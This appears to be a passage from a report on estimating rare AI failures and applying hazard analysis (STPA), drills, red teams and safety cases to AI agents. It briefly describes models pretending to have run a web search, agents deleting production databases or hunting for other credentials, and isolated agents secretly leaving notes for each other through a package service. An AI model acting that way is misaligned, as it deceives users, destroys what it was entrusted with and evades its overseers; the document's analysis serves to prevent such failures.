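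Angell and colleagues' results also show why one response per question is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They tested only single exchanges and judged harm with another model, which can make mistakes.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to make the event more common, then applied the same kind of correction. For some of the rarest events, this was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 on average. They tested small models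 on easily checked events, such as whether certain words appeared, rather than on failures such as deleted databases.

Estimates of very rare events are also hard to score fairly. An ordinary logarithmic measure assigns an infinite error to an estimate of exactly zero for something that can happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. That option is useful for safety, where underestimating a risk usually does more harm than overestimating it.

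OpenAI's approach is closer to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, had the new model write its own, and counted how often it misbehaved. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests.

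Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

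Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on real systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff, another model simulated the tools' responses using the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. This could make it practical to study an agent's behaviour without letting it damage anything.

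Simulations based on old conversations are still likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Larger or better-targeted samples would help catch such failures, but not those that depend on a new tool or ability that the old conversations never use.

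## Hazard analysis and drills: looking for failures that have not yet happened

Hazard analysis starts from what a system could do, so it can cover a new tool or permission before anyone has used it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find accidents in which every part works as intended, and several research teams have applied it to AI agents.

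The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a problem with rental cars on ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, so checking each part for faults would not have revealed the problem.

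### STPA applied to a coding agent

Suppose that an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain its order system. The agent has a database credential. A backup service copies the database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. An engineer must approve any command that deletes data. STPA has four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The shop could permanently lose its order records, or customers' data could leak. One hazard is that a single credential can delete the records and every backup. Reversing it gives a rule for the design: the shop must always have a recent copy that the agent can't delete.
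2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The engineer approves the agent's requests, the agent sends commands to the database, and the backup service makes and deletes copies. The diagram already exposes a weakness, because the engineer knows only what the agent's request says about a command.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if the timing or order is wrong, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
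4. **Work out how each could happen.** The engineer might approve a harmful deletion because the request calls it "cleanup" and the previous 200 requests were harmless.

The third step produces a table like this one:

| Control action | Missing | Given in the wrong situation | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data | Data that the shop promised to erase remains | Agent deletes a table still in use | Agent deletes the old table before copying its contents | Cleanup continues into current records |
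| Engineer approves a deletion | A legally required deletion waits for weeks | Engineer approves without reading | Approval comes after the table has gone back into use | A standing approval outlasts the job |
| Backup service copies data | No new copies for three weeks | Service copies corrupted data | Service copies the database halfway through an update | Copying stops before the last table |

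Now suppose that the agent deletes the live database and the shop restores last night's copy by the afternoon. An incident-driven list would probably include removing the agent's permission to delete production data and asking for a second approval. These are good fixes, but a successful restore hides several other problems:

| Unsafe condition | Would the incident reveal it? | Possible control |
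|---|---|---|
| Agent can delete live data | Yes | A credential without delete permission |
| The same credential can delete the backups | Only if someone checks what else it could do | Backups in a separate account |
| The engineer no longer reads requests | Perhaps, but it may look like one person's slip | A fixed block on the worst commands |
| Corrupted data gradually replaces every good copy | No, because last night's copy was good | Some copies kept for a year, with checks on their contents |
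| Many agents make the same mistake at once | No, because only one agent was involved | A shared limit on deletions by all agents |

To see why the last row matters, suppose the shop grows to 40 databases, each with its own agent running the same model. An update produces a misleading error message, and all 40 agents respond by deleting their databases. If each restore takes six hours and the backup service can do only one at a time, the last customer waits ten days. The shop's only earlier incident, in which the restore took an afternoon, would have made its recovery plan look adequate.

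One company may find a problem only through hazard analysis, while another has already learned of it from an incident. PocketOS learned that one token could reach both its data and its backups when it lost both. A thorough investigator at the shop might have found the shared credential without STPA. The advantage of STPA is that the team has to consider the credential even if nobody is curious about it.

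### How STPA compares with older methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Leveson (2003) judged system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) more complete than a fault tree in an early comparison.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also write that in some comparisons the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind tests like these would be the best evidence available, but Leveson and Thomas give no figures for them and have an interest in the method's reputation.

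Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a more independent test. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Time |
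|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Students produced more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took longer, which contradicts the claim that it costs less. They still produced about 10% more requirements per minute with STPA. They had only two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

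Each method's averages come from only three group reports. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently counted a requirement separately for each method that produced it. The result therefore doesn't show how many requirements STPA found that FMEA missed. No one tested whether the extra requirements would have prevented an accident.

A Google pilot cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is closer to the problem of agent controls. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. If that judgment is right, the result was well worth the effort, but the judgment depends on hindsight.

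Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain what STPA adds to Google's postmortems. Google has a tool that automatically reduces a service's computing quota when the service uses less than its allowance. Engineers had concentrated on whether the tool calculated the new quota correctly. STPA also has them examine the information the tool receives, and the way current use was measured turned out to be complicated and poorly understood.

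In 2021 the tool received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a drastic cut. A safety delay held the cut back for several weeks. The delay was a sensible control, but it failed because the system sent no warning about the pending cut, which eventually took effect and caused a major outage. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same weakness.

This example shows how STPA can find the cause of a failure even when no component is broken. It is weaker evidence that STPA can predict failures, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss present the analysis alongside an outage that had already happened. They also report that analyses of Google's most complex systems each took engineer-weeks and together found hundreds of scenarios before any outage. Some of these might never have caused one.

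### What analysts have found in agent systems

Hazard analysis depends on dangerous conditions being present before an incident, and for agents they usually are. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incidents and found that in 20 the environment allowed the agent's out-of-scope action to take effect. In six, the agent could not have completed its task within its limits. An analyst could have found both conditions in advance. The figure of 20 is partly due to selection, however, because incident reports seldom cover cases where barriers held.

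*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals this to colleagues in an email about moving a meeting. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

Analysts list what each affected person values, identify how each of those things could be lost, and derive requirements to prevent the losses. They then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule blocks private details from emails to people who aren't attending an event, and another requires the agent to notify every attendee if the event changes. A person has to confirm only the ambiguous cases, which should reduce approval fatigue.

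An automated check of a simplified model found leaks without the rules and none with them, while useful sequences of actions remained possible. This is promising, but the guarantee holds only if private data is labeled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built a system to enforce the rules on a real agent.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. Among their findings are problems that an incident list would be likely to miss:

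- The same policies set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the thresholds for alerts. If staff relax them all to save time, the safeguards weaken together, even though each change looks reasonable.
- A new model may arrive overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent writes tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge its work, so its mistakes can become part of the standard.
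- Published safety frameworks name someone who can expand a deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. They also list a stop command that arrives too late. STPA requires analysts to consider lateness for every command, so any analysis that includes a stop command will contain this entry. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026 is therefore little evidence that the analysis predicts well. A better test is whether the analysis leads a company to find the particular fault in its own shutdown.

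Mylius analysed a similar setting and identified organisational causes of a late shutdown. These included pressure to finish research and security staff without the authority to insist on stopping, neither of which a technical test of the stop button would reveal.

### Premortems, drills, red teams and safety cases

A premortem is a quicker way to look ahead, taking about an hour. Before starting a project, a team imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, designed it to make doubts easier to voice. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence may be useful, but the experiment did not test whether premortems make plans succeed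 more often.

In a fault-injection drill, engineers deliberately break something and watch how the system responds. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random. Drills are particularly useful for checking controls that engineers have drawn in a diagram and assumed will work. For example, a team could give an agent a mismatched credential in an isolated copy of production, then see whether the agent asks for help or searches for another credential.

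Drills can uncover failures that depend on exact conditions. The database in Huang and colleagues' study recovered from nine seconds of reduced computing power but not from ten, a limit nobody could have found from a diagram. The main drawbacks are that drills take engineers' time and can cause a real outage. A drill also tests only the fault that someone chose to introduce.

Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so they can discover combinations that its designers never considered. OpenAI, for example, uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. The benefit is clear when red teamers find a hole and engineers close it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because an attacker with more skill or time might succeed. Red teaming is also a poor substitute for studying accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong table isn't trying to defeat any controls.

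A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why it is safe to proceed, instead of waiting for someone to prove that it isn't. Safety cases take skilled staff time and need updating when the model or its surroundings change. No published measurement yet shows that OpenAI's safety cases have reduced harm.

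A safety case can't cover a hazard its writers never identified, so Mylius proposes checking its coverage against the scenarios STPA produces. The writers also need to be willing to conclude that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

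### Imagination, long lists and missing evidence

Analysts can examine only the parts of a system they include. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, but this applies only to the commands on the diagram. Someone drawing OpenAI's evaluation system might have shown the package service only as a source of software, and the table would then have had no row for agents using it to exchange messages. Asking how isolated agents could communicate might have revealed the problem, but the analyst would first have had to think of communication as a hazard. Anthropic's security effort in April 2026 similarly missed evaluations because it focused on threats to the company itself.

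The results of a hazard analysis also depend on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Potts, Anderson and colleagues note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014) that earlier research had found that some methods used in healthcare had low reliability. Bringing in people from outside the team should help, especially people who run the system at night or would be harmed if it failed.

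Language models could reduce the effort this work takes, but they also add risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and identifies hazards including unrecorded model calls and a report that goes out with known errors. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that doing so can skew which scenarios people consider.

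The most important hazard can also be easy to miss in a long list. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes a study that identified 102 risks. The study's top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, so a hospital could reasonably have started with those. But that ranking depended on people's estimates, which are least reliable for rare, severe failures. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their own findings because they lacked the operational data.

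A team can often set priorities without estimating probabilities. STPA links each unsafe action to a loss, so the team can start with irreversible losses and look for easy ways to prevent them. If moving the shop's backups to a separate account takes an afternoon, the shop should do it whether the chance of losing everything is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

The most serious objection is that none of these comparisons and pilots measured whether organisations that used STPA later had fewer accidents. Researchers mostly count findings, many of which may never matter. This gap is partly unavoidable because severe failures are rare. Suppose 1% of companies suffer a severe agent failure each year and hazard analysis halves the risk. In a one-year trial with 1,000 companies in each group, there would be on average ten failures without the analysis and five with it, a difference that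 could easily be due to chance.

As a more practical test, analysts could store a dated copy of their hazard list and compare it with the incidents of the following two years, counting the incidents it covered and the controls it prompted. They should also record the list's length, since a list that is long and vague enough will seem to predict any incident.

### Using incidents to test the analysis

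Hazard analysis and incident reports can correct each other. Leveson and Thomas argue that a hazard engineers thought they had eliminated should never occur. If it does, the company needs to fix the analysis or the assumption behind it, as well as the immediate fault. Google uses STPA to anticipate hazards and a related method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), to investigate past incidents. CAST uses the same kind of diagram, so investigators can compare what happened with what the analysts expected.

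The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why assumptions need checking. Leveson and Thomas explain that the safety design relied on two air traffic controllers being on duty, on pilots following their collision-warning system if it contradicted a controller, and on the airline training them to do so. The Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and the airline had long neglected the training. Someone could have discovered both problems before the collision.

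They recommend recording how and when to check each important assumption, and what to do if it proves false. For the online shop, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Check | Response if false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete the backups | Try it on a test copy after every change of permissions | Suspend the agent until someone removes the access |
| The engineer reads requests | Include a fake deletion request each month | Block such commands automatically |
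| The shop can restore every database within a day | Restore all of them together once a quarter | Limit how many agents can work at once |

Near misses then become useful. If the agent tries to delete a backup and fails, the shop learns that the separation works and is needed. If the agent reaches the backups by a route missing from the diagram, the shop should look for other conclusions that relied on the same mistake. Ezell and colleagues note that their framework for analysing agent incidents can also help explain hazards, so a team can use it before any harm occurs.

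OpenAI had an opportunity of this kind in May 2026, when an agent left a note for others on the package service. The agents were supposed to be unable to communicate, so the note would have added a new line connecting all of them on a diagram of the agents.
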